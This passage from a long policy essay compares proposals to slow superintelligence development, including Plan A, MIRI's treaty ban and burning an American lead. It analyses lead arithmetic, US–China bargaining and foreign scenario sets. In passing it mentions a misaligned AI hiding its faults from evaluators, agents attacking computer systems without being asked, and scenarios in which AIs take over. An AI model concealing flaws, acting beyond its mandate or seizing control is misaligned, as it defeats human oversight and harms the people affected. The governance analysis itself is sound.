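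The concession about authoritarianism is the most serious. The treaty would have governments monitor researchers, punish forbidden work and concentrate computing power in places they can watch. A government could abuse these powers, for example by declaring a critic's research dangerous. Scher and colleagues reply in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the present course is more dangerous, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. That is a good argument against racing but a weaker one against Plan A, which also tries to prevent such a concentration of power while making AI research public instead of banning much of it.

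### Would a ban last?

The AI Futures Project thinks that people can delay superintelligence but can't prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that the project objects to Plan S because governments would be hard to persuade and a ban might collapse and restart the race.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, thinks an international pause or slowdown has a 35–40% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously weakened within five years. If that risk stayed the same in each five-year period, a deal would have only about a 15% chance of surviving intact for 20 years. The estimate is also a problem for Plan A, which needs a deal to last roughly ten years, because the chance of that would be about 39%. Lifland expects better AI to help governments stabilise Plan A over time, but he isn't confident of this.

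Lifland's main argument for Plan A over a ban is that the world would gain more before any collapse of the agreement. If it failed after three years, researchers under Plan A would have spent that time studying alignment with steadily better AIs, while researchers under a ban would have had the same time but weaker tools. He still prefers a ban to racing, sabotaging rivals or using an American lead to work on safety. If agreements were very unlikely to fail, he thinks a ban might even be better than Plan A.

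That advantage disappears if Nate Soares is right that people who work with AIs on alignment would settle on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like current methods. Scher and colleagues warn that early AGIs may not be capable enough to solve alignment, while more capable ones may be too dangerous to use. Researchers would also need to know either that the AI was honestly trying to help or that they could get good work from it even if it wasn't.

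This disagreement matters more than the one about how long treaties last. If AIs can do alignment research that people can check, a ban delays the work that would make it safe to lift. If they can't, Plan A produces false confidence along with more powerful AI, and even a ban that eventually collapses would be safer.

Supporters of a ban also value its simplicity. Under Plan A, regulators have to decide again and again whether the next model is safe, while companies press them to approve it. A ban prohibits superintelligence unless there is very strong agreement to proceed. The MIRI treaty is less simple than that, since officials would have to approve techniques, grant exemptions and decide which research leads towards superintelligence. But officials could refuse when unsure, and a mistaken refusal would usually mean a lost benefit rather than a catastrophe.

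It is also unclear which plan would win political support more easily. In *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, an online discussion, one participant argued that political momentum favoured a shutdown, and called handing control to AI within little more than a decade "indescribably abhorrent". Another replied that no ban could last for millennia, and that the world would face the same choice again when it ended. That objection holds for a permanent ban, but MIRI's treaty only needs to last until people can build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

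### Dismantling the chip industry

A renewed race is most to be feared if the chips still exist when the agreement collapses. A commenter on Plan A proposed that, as part of the deal, the United States, its allies and China destroy many of their AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines inside those factories. They would also disperse the engineers who know how to build replacements. If the treaty later failed, governments would have to rebuild the industry before they could race.

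The AI Futures Project answered that a ban might be as good as Plan A, or better, but it worried about a hidden project with 100,000 chips. Such a project would be tiny compared with the legal data centres under Plan A, but it might be the most powerful AI project anywhere in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. After a decade of secret work, it could be close to automating AI research.

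Scher and colleagues considered eliminating existing AI chips and the factories that make them. They estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to build what superintelligence requires, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. They still decided to keep the chips, because they think inspectors can monitor them and because people would lose the use of today's AI without them. Destroying the factories would affect more than AI, since some of the same production lines make chips for phones.

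Scher and colleagues suggest two less drastic ways to make a collapse safer: kill switches like those in Plan A, or chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. Both would leave AI available during the ban and make it harder to restart the race afterwards. But a hidden project could avoid such controls by using older chips, which governments would still have to find.

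### Public consent and what comes after

In October 2025, a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and controllably. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement, including researchers and public figures.

The second condition makes public consent part of success. By this standard, even a safe superintelligence would be a failure if a company or government built it against people's wishes. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* would fail because the public never learns the terms of the real treaty. Plan A might pass in countries where voters supported the handover to AI, but most of the world has no vote in its scenario.

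The signatures show that many people hold this view of success, but not how common it is among the public. The statement also leaves open whose support would count, and how anyone would measure it in China, where citizens can't vote their leaders out. If the public never agreed, the prohibition would have to stay in place.

Scher and colleagues present their treaty as one way to put the statement into practice, but they don't list public support among their suggested conditions for ending the ban. Those conditions include an alignment research field with years of successful results, expert consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. Leaders might also require progress on unemployment and the concentration of power. Requiring votes in national legislatures would bring the treaty closer to the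 statement, at least in democracies.

The treaty has no expiry date, but Scher and colleagues don't intend the ban to be permanent. In an appendix, they describe one possible path in six stages, with the treaty taking effect in the fourth. In the fifth, the world works on alignment and on the social and political dangers of superintelligence. On the sixth, "Safe implementation of superintelligence", they write only one sentence, saying that the world will apply the solutions it has found.

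A ban is therefore better understood as a way to leave the choice of an ending for later. It prevents several bad endings while it holds, but it doesn't settle who would control a superintelligence or how it would be used. An advocate of Plan A objected that MIRI has no good exit plan, particularly because its restrictions would slow much of today's alignment research. A defender answered that the treaty creates a body that can change the rules when someone produces convincing evidence of safety, and that people will know more by then. Some supporters hope to use the time to make human researchers more intelligent, so that they could solve alignment without relying on AI.

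The draft reasonably leaves technical decisions to people who will know more, but it already settles who would make them. The United States and China could agree to lift the ban without anyone else's consent, and either could keep it in place even if the rest of the world wanted to proceed. They might also act out of fear. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders who suspected a secret project might have to choose between trusting the treaty and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

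## Does a slowdown need an American lead, or produce an American win?

A treaty would slow AI development in both the United States and China, but many Americans who want a slowdown would start with steps the United States can take alone. They often argue that the country can slow down without falling behind because it is ahead. Critics suspect that a slowdown on those terms is a more careful way of winning the race.

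A slowdown *needs* an American lead if a country without one would lose the race by delaying. It *produces* an American win if the United States delays and still ends up able to dictate terms. Either can be true without the other. The United States might use its whole lead for safety work and finish level with China, or it might start level, slow down under a treaty, and pull ahead years later when the treaty expires.

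A slowdown needs an American lead if the plan would fail with China exactly level with the United States at the start. It produces an American win if the United States could impose terms on China at the end. Being richer or slightly ahead isn't enough to count as a win.

| Ending | Needs an American lead? | Produces an American win? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slowdown ending of *AI 2027* | Yes, in compute | Yes |
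| Plan C: spend the lead on safety | Yes | Probably, if any lead remains |
| Plan B: sabotage rivals to buy time | Yes, or sabotage that creates one | Probably |
| Plan A: verified slowdown | No, once both countries sign | No, an enforced tie |
| MIRI's ban | No, once both countries sign | No, though America keeps the best existing models |

Only the plans in which the United States slows down without China's agreement need an American lead. These plans also tend to end in an American win, because the United States intends to resume development before China catches up.

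### Burning the lead

Plan C is the simplest of these. When the leader gets close to a dangerous capability, it pauses capabilities work and moves researchers and chips to alignment, then resumes before its rival catches up. This is called burning the lead, because the leader uses up its months of advantage on safety work. No foreign government has to agree to it or admit inspectors, so it is much easier to begin than a treaty.

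Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead, meaning that its rival needs *L* months to build what the leader already has. If the rival gains *r* months for each month of delay, the lead after *t* months is *L* − *rt*, and it runs out after *L*/*r* months. The leader can therefore take a safety pause of *P* months without falling behind only if *rP* is no greater than *L*.

If the leader stops completely and the rival carries on as before, *r* is 1. It is lower if the leader only slows down, or if the rival slows down too. It can rise above 1 if the rival's AI starts to speed up its research.

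| Situation | *L* | *r* | Lead runs out after | Position after a 12-month pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader stops, rival carries on | 8 | 1 | 8 months | Rival 4 months ahead |
| Rival's research speeds up | 8 | 2 | 4 months | Rival 16 months ahead |
| Rival slows to half speed | 8 | 0.5 | 16 months | Leader 2 months ahead |
| Leader starts with a larger lead | 24 | 1 | 24 months | Leader 12 months ahead |
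| Both stop under a treaty | 8 | 0 | Never | Leader 8 months ahead |
| Treaty with a small secret project | 8 | 0.1 | 80 months | Leader 6.8 months ahead |

Extra compute can raise *L* if the leader has it before the pause. During the pause, it can also shorten *P*, because alignment researchers need chips for their experiments. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain pauses for three months with only a two-month lead, and would have lost that lead without the merger.

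A treaty changes *r*. If both countries actually stop, *r* is zero and the size of the lead no longer matters, because two countries that start level stay level. Plan A and the ban therefore don't need a lead once they are in force.

Nobody knows *P*. Kokotajlo, who now dismisses the three months in *AI 2027*, told 80,000 Hours that he expects several halts on the way to superintelligence, because researchers may have to go back and restart training with a different design. He also warns that a misaligned AI could hide its faults, so a company might not find out that it had stopped too briefly. An eight-month lead is more than enough if *P* is three months, but covers less than a quarter of *P* if it is three years.

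Plan C has another weakness, even when the calculation works. The rival's progress determines when the pause must end, whether or not the alignment research is finished. A company that is still unsure about its AI in the last month will have to choose between deploying it and falling behind.

### How far ahead is the United States?

A 2026 paper by Tim Fist, Saif Khan and colleagues for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts American models about eight months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The lead may have grown recently. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, puts it at nine months, up from three to six, after Washington and the American AI companies moved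 in November to block smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation. Graylin's estimate is much lower, at two or three months.

The gap in compute is wider. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States produces 50–100 times as much AI computing power as China but has access to only about ten times as much. China smuggles, rents and legally buys American chips, and may have others made through front companies. The White House has asserted that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, was trained on Nvidia chips in Thailand.

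In November, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, examined what China can do with its own hardware. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, they used satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. It is one of China's largest AI data centres, but has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They project that the Huawei site will remain far behind until at least 2028. Two sites may not be representative of their countries, particularly when Chinese companies train models abroad, but the comparison suggests how much China would lose if it could no longer rent foreign chips.

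How long a lead a country gets from having more chips depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. The Institute for Progress reports that training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold each year. If those improvements reach China, it could match today's American models in about a year with a tenth of the compute. If efficiency improved a hundredfold each year, it would need only six months. Faster progress can therefore shorten the leader's head start even if the gap in chips stays the same, unless the leader keeps its discoveries to itself.

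### Aschenbrenner and Amodei in 2024

The idea of using a lead to make AI safer was already familiar. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that a close race would leave no time to make superintelligence safe. If the United States had a comfortable lead, he wrote, it could give up some of it for alignment work during an intelligence explosion. Once it was clear that America would win, it could offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for accepting limits on the spread of superintelligence.

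That October, Amodei proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage by securing its chip supply and moving quickly. It would then use its military superiority and the offer of a share in AI's benefits to bring other countries into the coalition. Anthropic later put democratic leadership first among the priorities it set out around the Paris AI summit.

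Both proposals need an American lead and produce an American win. Aschenbrenner's deal comes only after the contest is effectively over, so it resembles a victor's terms more than a joint slowdown. The proposals of 2026 rely less openly on victory, partly because AI had begun to do much more of the research that improves AI.

### Pacing with a lead in hand

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research. The signatories wrote that companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down alone.

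The Institute for Progress discussed the letter and tried to define "pacing". Governments and companies would first agree which kinds of automated AI research were too dangerous. A company that crossed one of those thresholds would have incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as safety research, defences against misuse, or bringing existing AI to more users. AI might still improve faster than it does today. Fist, Khan and colleagues don't think the evidence justifies such a step yet, but they propose 23 preparatory measures that they consider worthwhile even if the danger proves small.

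Seven of the measures would extend the American lead, to give the United States "more time and leverage". Tighter controls on chips and chip-making machines could raise the compute advantage above a hundredfold and add several months. The American AI industry, which has an interest in the answer, estimates that stopping distillation could add about seven more. In the best case the lead might exceed two years, but the extra compute would have to add at least nine months to the existing eight and the seven from stopping distillation. Companies with a longer lead could move chips from automated research to alignment and security without fearing that China would overtake them.

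But Fist, Khan and colleagues want to hold the lead for now and prepare for a time when it no longer protects anyone. They warn that China could erase it by stealing a model, and they expect dangerous capabilities to spread widely eventually. They also want better technology for verifying how a rival uses its chips, a field with barely 50 people. Without that technology, they think, governments that wanted a reliable agreement would have to use blunt methods, such as shutting down data centres.

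Amodei also wants both a slowdown and an American lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacking computer systems without being asked to. He argues that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, but that today's models are well worth studying. Under his plan, American companies would coordinate first, and democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones without giving up the American lead.

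In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He proposes a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

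Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so the later training run can start from better methods. A 60–90 day wait throughout the industry would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

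Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated how long the waiting period would delay superintelligence. The delays don't simply add up from model to model, because a company that can't yet use its newest model keeps using the previous one, which is only slightly worse. They used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's.

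If *r* is 1, a 126-day delay would use up about half of an eight-month lead. The United States would still be ahead, but it would gain only a third of the one year that Amodei gives as his lower figure. He could reply that the waiting period is one of five measures and that regulators could lengthen it. Gaining a full year would still use up more than the current lead, unless China slowed down too.

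Lifland's main disagreement is about *P*. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, so the United States will probably need China's agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. He would have the United States resume only if China were determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to hold China back. This fallback is Plan B, and unlike his preferred plan, it depends on the American lead.

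### Would China slow down too?

The lead may last longer than the simple sum suggests. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Chinese progress largely follows from American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China as well. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that if American companies have less capable models, Chinese companies have less to learn from by distillation, and spies have worse models and algorithms to steal.

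In the formula, this lowers *r*. If China slowed to half speed, an eight-month lead would last 16 months, long enough for the slowdown proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). The paper proposes letting companies spend no more than 15% of their compute on making AI more capable, and estimates that this cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An eight-month lead could cover that year only if *r* were no more than two-thirds. Larsen and Dean don't think a year would be enough, and want governments to use it to set up Plan A or a ban.

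Nobody has measured *r*, however. *America First* also argues that slower American progress would probably hold back open models from other countries, but admits this is speculation. It suggests that American companies could preserve their lead by delaying the release of new capabilities without slowing their internal work nearly as much. But the Institute for Progress warns that a growing gap between a company's private models and those available to the public could concentrate power in the company.

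Measures that make *L* larger can also make *r* larger. China slows down with the United States only to the extent that it depends on American models and methods. If Washington blocks distillation and theft, the American lead may grow, but China's remaining progress will be its own and will continue when America pauses. A 15-month lead with *r* at 1 lasts 15 months, while an eight-month lead with *r* at 0.5 lasts 16 months. Blocking distillation may still be wise for other reasons, but its supporters can't claim both the longer lead and the full benefit of China's dependence.

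### What happens if the lead shrinks?

Suppose the lead fell to two months, the low end of Graylin's estimate. Plan C would then allow a pause of about two months, which on Kokotajlo's view would have almost no value. A supporter who thinks alignment is nearly solved could still use the pause, but would have very little room for error.

Amodei's position would be the hardest to maintain. If a 60-day waiting period delayed American superintelligence by four months, the delay would exceed the whole lead, and he would have to give up either the delay or his insistence that democracies come first. He doesn't have to choose at present. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei answers the objection about China by saying that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that the United States has other ways to restrain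 China. Mowshowitz agrees. The argument is sound for delays of a few months, but it depends on export controls that Washington has often enforced badly.

A smaller lead would weaken the Institute for Progress's case for extra time but strengthen its case for verification, because the United States would need an agreement sooner. The United States could slow down alone and still keep a small lead if China were close behind only because it copied American work. If China had caught up through its own research, *L* would be small and *r* close to 1, and China would take the lead almost at once.

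Plan A and the ban would still work as designed, although China would have less need of either.

### Does a lead bring a deal closer?

The Institute for Progress expects a longer lead to give America more leverage in negotiations. The opposite worry is that a government that expects to win has no reason to negotiate. Both can be right, as a simple example shows.

Suppose each government values winning the race at 10, losing it at 0 and a secure tie at 6, and that the United States has a probability *p* of winning. Racing is worth 10*p* to the United States, so it prefers the tie only if *p* is below 60%. China, whose chance of winning is 1 − *p*, prefers the tie only if *p* is above 40%. If a longer American lead raised *p* from 50% to 80%, China would be more eager to agree to a tie, but the United States would prefer to race.

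The United States might still accept a deal that favoured it. With *p* at 80%, racing is worth 8 to the United States and 2 to China, so terms worth 9 and 3 would be better for both. This is roughly Aschenbrenner's deal from a position of strength. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, doubts that China would accept such terms if they left it permanently in second place. He still wants Washington to be ready to threaten to throttle China to get a deal that binds both countries. On this view, a lead is useful as something to bargain with, provided the United States is willing to trade it away.

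Fear of the technology changes this calculation more than the lead does. If both governments believed a race had a 30% chance of ending with nobody in control of AI, an outcome worth 0 to each, racing would be worth only 7*p* to the United States. Both would then prefer an equal tie whenever *p* was between about 14% and 86%. Convincing evidence that AI is hard to align could therefore make a deal possible even when one country is well ahead.

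A very large lead also carries a risk that the example leaves out. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. China might negotiate, but it might also turn to sabotage while it still could.

Timing makes the lead harder to use. A government can use its lead for safety or as leverage in negotiations, but it can't bargain with months it has already used. Lifland wants to pause first, partly to show China that the United States is serious. With an eight-month lead and *r* at 1, China would catch up eight months into the pause, so a Chinese government that wanted better terms would have good reason to prolong the talks.

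## Futures that neither community portrays

Almost every ending by American security analysts or AI-safety forecasters depends on what Washington and Beijing decide, whether or not it includes a slowdown. A single counterexample would refute the claim that other futures are missing altogether, so six kinds of ending are worth checking for: one that China leads, one in which middle powers or poorer countries hold a real veto, one in which AI stays limited and spreads slowly, one that legislatures or the public choose, one with several aligned AIs under different governments, and one whose authors care how the AIs themselves fare. Two sets of scenarios from outside the United States come close to several of these.

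### Scenario sets from Europe and Canada

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) contains five scenarios written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how many developers control it, and each has two endings.

| Ending | What happens | Europe's part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A Bright Winter | AI stops improving much, and cheap, useful systems spread gradually | Builds on open models and nearly catches up |
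| Decentralised Mayhem | Researchers break the safeguards on a powerful open model, and cybercrime soars | Resists limits on open models, then sets up a cross-border cyber police force |
| The Agent Economy | AI agents do about 40% of the mental work in the American economy | Trails the United States and has no role in the ending |
| Silicon Blackmail | Three American companies get their way by threatening to withdraw their AI | Weakens its data rules under that threat |
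| Licensed Utopia | A treaty licenses advanced AI and shares out some of the revenue | Gives computing power to safety research and signs the treaty |
| Unstable Pause | The United States and China stop releasing better models but keep building them | Can't study the models it wants to make safe |
| Hot War | China invades Taiwan, and the two powers attack each other's data centres | Depends on American AI and has no say |
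| Multipolar World | A nuclear standoff ends in a fragile truce on military AI | Helps inspect both sides and becomes a third power |
| The Cognitive Revolution | Mostly benign AIs run a rich world, and people stop to decide what they want | Has settled for adopting other countries' AI |
| Loss of Control | Misaligned AIs take over and leave people a few safe zones | Has settled for adopting other countries' AI |

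Özcan and colleagues don't define success. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents the scenarios as a way for policy-makers to test their plans, and warns that concentrated AI power threatens the sovereignty of others, "the EU in particular". European independence therefore matters in these stories much as American power does in RAND's, but Europe doesn't dominate the world in any of the ten endings. The better endings have wide access to AI, time for people to adapt, and some check on whoever has the most powerful systems.

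The Canadian set came from a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, ran it with the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three numbers of leading developers, which gave 30 possible worlds in 2030. They developed five of these:

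- In "AI Stall", AI barely improves after 2026, but people use it far more.
- In "Precarious Precipice", AI stops just short of AGI and might start improving again at any moment.
- In "Hypercompetition", two or more companies or governments each control a superintelligence.
- In "Hyperpower", only one does.
- In "Rogue ASI", nobody controls the superintelligence.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose these worlds to expose dangers that governments neglect, so none was meant as a good ending. The closest to one is in a footnote, which describes a version of "Precarious Precipice" in which governments everywhere ban AGI and superintelligence, and people keep using the very capable AI they already have. They think this world could be highly prosperous and much less dangerous than one in which progress had merely paused by itself. They would keep the ban until the risk was found tolerable through a legitimate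 and qualified process. Their standard is global safety and proper authorisation, and it doesn't include Canada's relative power.

### A good ending led by China

Neither community portrays a good ending in which a Chinese project reaches AGI first or Beijing brokers the agreement that keeps everyone safe. In such an ending, the AI would stay under control, other countries would keep their independence, and Chinese people would be better off without their government having to fall first. In *AI 2027*, Chinese people get to vote only after a coup planned with American help, and RAND counts a Chinese lead as a loss.

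At the Ottawa workshop, participants who discussed a superintelligence under Chinese control identified no benefits, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". They cited China's authoritarian government and Canada's alliance with the United States. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed, some suggested that Canada should hope to be on good terms with the United States. Another group discussed an American superintelligence and was also worried, naming nuclear war as the main risk, but its members did debate the system's possible benefits.

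In the European set, a Chinese company releases powerful models openly, partly to stop American firms from dominating the world. Terrorists then use one of them to plan an attack with an engineered virus. The world later prospers in "The Cognitive Revolution", but under the guidance of AIs rather than China.

Official statements come closest to a Chinese account of a good future. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, told a conference in Shanghai in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He called for AI to remain under human control at all times and for a global framework agreed by consensus among countries, with an important role for the United Nations. He also announced that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed, had been set up in Shanghai. Over five years, he said, China would offer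 developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes and seminars, and give 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system. Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AI an international public good.

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects similar statements going back to 2017. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition between countries to a "gray rhino", an obvious threat that people ignore. China's ambassador to the United Nations said in 2023 that humanity must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. In 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Some Chinese scientists go much further than the officials. Yi Zeng, a leader of China's AI safety institute, told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction and that it might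 take decades to give a superintelligence practical reasons to protect people.

MIRI wants a treaty and chose statements that suggest China would negotiate one. The collection quotes Xi's warning about loss of control but not the first point of his speech, that countries should seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to develop AI and encourage open source. MIRI's proposed ban would stop much of that work. Xi's speech also doesn't mention superintelligence or suggest slowing down.

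The official statements imply a world in which governments control AI, no country dominates the others, and poorer countries share the benefits. They don't explain how citizens could hold a government with powerful AI to account. A country that is behind has obvious reasons to say nobody should dominate, and rules made by consensus would also give Beijing a veto. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) describes Xi's AI diplomacy as a challenge to American dominance.

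China's conduct fits some of these aims better than others. It founded the new organisation, but in September 2026 it also backed an American framework for light AI regulation at the G20 group of large economies, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). That doesn't contradict Xi's call for global governance, since a country can want few regulators at home and common rules abroad, but it shows little eagerness for strict limits. In the same week, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over AI. China has also kept building its own technology, which Fortune (2026) links to American restrictions on what China can buy.

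A better test of Chinese intentions would be whether Beijing let foreign inspectors into its data centres, which no agreement has yet required. Until one does, the statements are much stronger evidence that Chinese leaders would discuss limits on AI than that they would accept them.

A speech also leaves out the details that make a scenario useful, such as what China would do if the United States refused, or how the new organisation would settle a dispute. Someone may well have written a fuller version in Chinese, but the influential English-language scenario sets don't contain one.

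### A real veto for middle powers and poorer countries

A group of smaller countries with a real veto could stop the United States and China from building a more dangerous AI, even if both wanted to build it. *AI 2040* gives most countries little more than observer status.

"Licensed Utopia" comes closest to a veto. In 2031 the United States, China, the European Union and dozens of other countries sign a treaty that lets companies develop AI up to a set level of capability. Members review the limit every year and can raise it only by a supermajority. Özcan and colleagues don't give detailed voting rules, but if the treaty had 45 members with one vote each and required two-thirds, any 16 could block a higher limit. In the only vote they describe, the members raise the limit, and they don't describe what the United States or China would do if outvoted. Poorer countries get money as well as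 votes, because licensed companies pay a 25% tax that members share out by population and need.

"Multipolar World" offers a more believable reason for great powers to concede power. The United States and China can't verify each other's promises after their standoff, so they let the European Union and several neutral countries mediate, and let outside auditors work in their data centres. Every new crisis forces them to give the auditors more authority. The Europeans then argue that they can't monitor systems they don't understand, and win permission to build their own advanced AI on condition that the United States and China oversee their supply chains. Europe gains power because its rivals need its help, but this mostly turns one middle power into a great power and does little for India or Nigeria.

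An earlier episode in the same scenario shows how weak such leverage can be. European companies make machines that chip factories need. Without warning Brussels, the United States bars those companies from selling the machines to China. The Europeans protest and reveal a secret American AI project, and the United States threatens to withdraw its AI products from Europe. European leaders then soften their statements.

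Middle powers have made their own proposals, although these are principles rather than scenarios. In November 2025, Indian prime minister Narendra Modi called for a global compact on AI. According to Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*, the compact would require human oversight, transparency and safety by design, and restrict the use of AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. The Deccan Herald pointed out that the proposal went against the position of the Trump administration, which had rejected centralised control by international bodies.

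The G20 then moved towards the American position. In September 2026 all its members agreed to be cautious about creating new regulatory systems for AI (TechRepublic, *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*, 2026). The G20 Research Group (2026) published a related set of voluntary objectives on prosperity.

Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, which the UK Prime Minister's Office published in November 2026. The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI could soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction.

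The compact implies an ending in which people remain in charge because most major governments have promised to keep them there. Britain would help write the rules, a larger role than most scenarios give it. But none of the four subjects includes a power to stop anyone's project, so a G20 member could refuse to sign and keep building. To turn the compact into a veto, its members would have to attach a penalty serious enough to matter to the United States and China, such as losing access to chip-making machines, and stay united when either country retaliated.

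Poorer countries have the least influence. Xi's offer to them is training, cooperation centres and weather warnings, and his speech didn't explain how the new organisation would make decisions. "Licensed Utopia" is the only one of these endings in which their votes might stop something.

### AI that stays limited

Both foreign sets include a world in which AI stops improving. In "A Bright Winter", a leading company uses five times as much computing power for a single training run as anyone before it and gets only a modest improvement. Investors panic, but people keep using AI for coding, research and companionship, and doctors learn to check its diagnoses. By 2029 AI seems like just another tool. Özcan and colleagues described progress levelling off by late 2026, which did not happen, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota call their own stall "highly unrealistic". These endings also involve fairly weak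 AI.

The Canadian footnote about a ban on AGI describes a future in which AI is powerful but limited. By 2030 AI beats people at many computer tasks, and millions of humanoid robots work in factories and other specialised jobs. The economy grows fast enough to give everyone a high standard of living, if governments share out the gains. Cass-Beggs and da Mota admit that the ban would be hard to maintain. AI-safety writers also imagine long periods of limited AI, but Plan A and MIRI's treaty treat these mainly as time to prepare for more powerful AI.

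Neither community portrays a future in which superintelligence arrives but is less powerful than expected. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, thinks this possibility deserves more attention. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes him as saying that *AI 2040* seemed so implausible he didn't know where to start. He sees a deep divide between those who think superintelligence "implies near-omnipotence" and those, like him, who don't.

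An AI might reason far better than any person and still have to wait for experiments to finish, factories to open and officials to decide. In that case, the first country to build it would gain an advantage, perhaps a large one, but its rivals would have time to respond. This would make it much less likely that a few months' lead decides the future or that an AI suddenly takes over.

Some of the Ottawa participants made the same argument, even though their scenario gave whoever controlled a superintelligence "effective omnipotence" over everyone else. Several said that energy, costs and supply chains would limit the superintelligence. Others doubted that it could solve most global problems, which they thought persist because of a lack of political will rather than a lack of good ideas.

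Mowshowitz concedes he has found no argument that would persuade people like Lee. He says anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A. That is a fair answer to doubts about timing, but Lee also doubts how powerful superintelligence would be. Even if it arrived next year, it could be unable to do most of what these scenarios require.

The usual reply is that governments need a plan for the extreme case even if it is unlikely. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible not to prepare. This is a good argument for planning, but not for every plan. If a fifth of those cases would end in catastrophe without preparation, the overall risk of catastrophe would be 1%. That would easily justify research on inspecting data centres. It is much less clear that it would justify capping AI everywhere for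 a decade, since in 95% of cases the cap would have delayed useful technology without any benefit.

A government that imposes strict controls on AI can also do harm if it has prepared for the wrong future. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that controls meant to contain a superintelligence would concentrate the technology in fewer hands. They think that if AI stays limited, this concentration is one of its main dangers, and making AI widely available is the best protection.

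Governments could reduce this conflict by preparing now and acting later. They could develop inspection methods, work out the terms of an agreement and decide in advance which AI abilities would bring it into force. If Lee is right, AI will never reach that threshold, and governments will have lost little by preparing. But they might recognise too late that AI has reached it, which is why Cass-Beggs and da Mota would rather put some burdensome measures in place immediately.

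### Outcomes that legislatures or the public choose

If the public really chose the outcome, it could choose one the scenario's author disliked. In such a future, voters would hear an honest account of the risks, a parliament could refuse permission for a new AI, and the companies would obey. A later parliament could reverse the decision.

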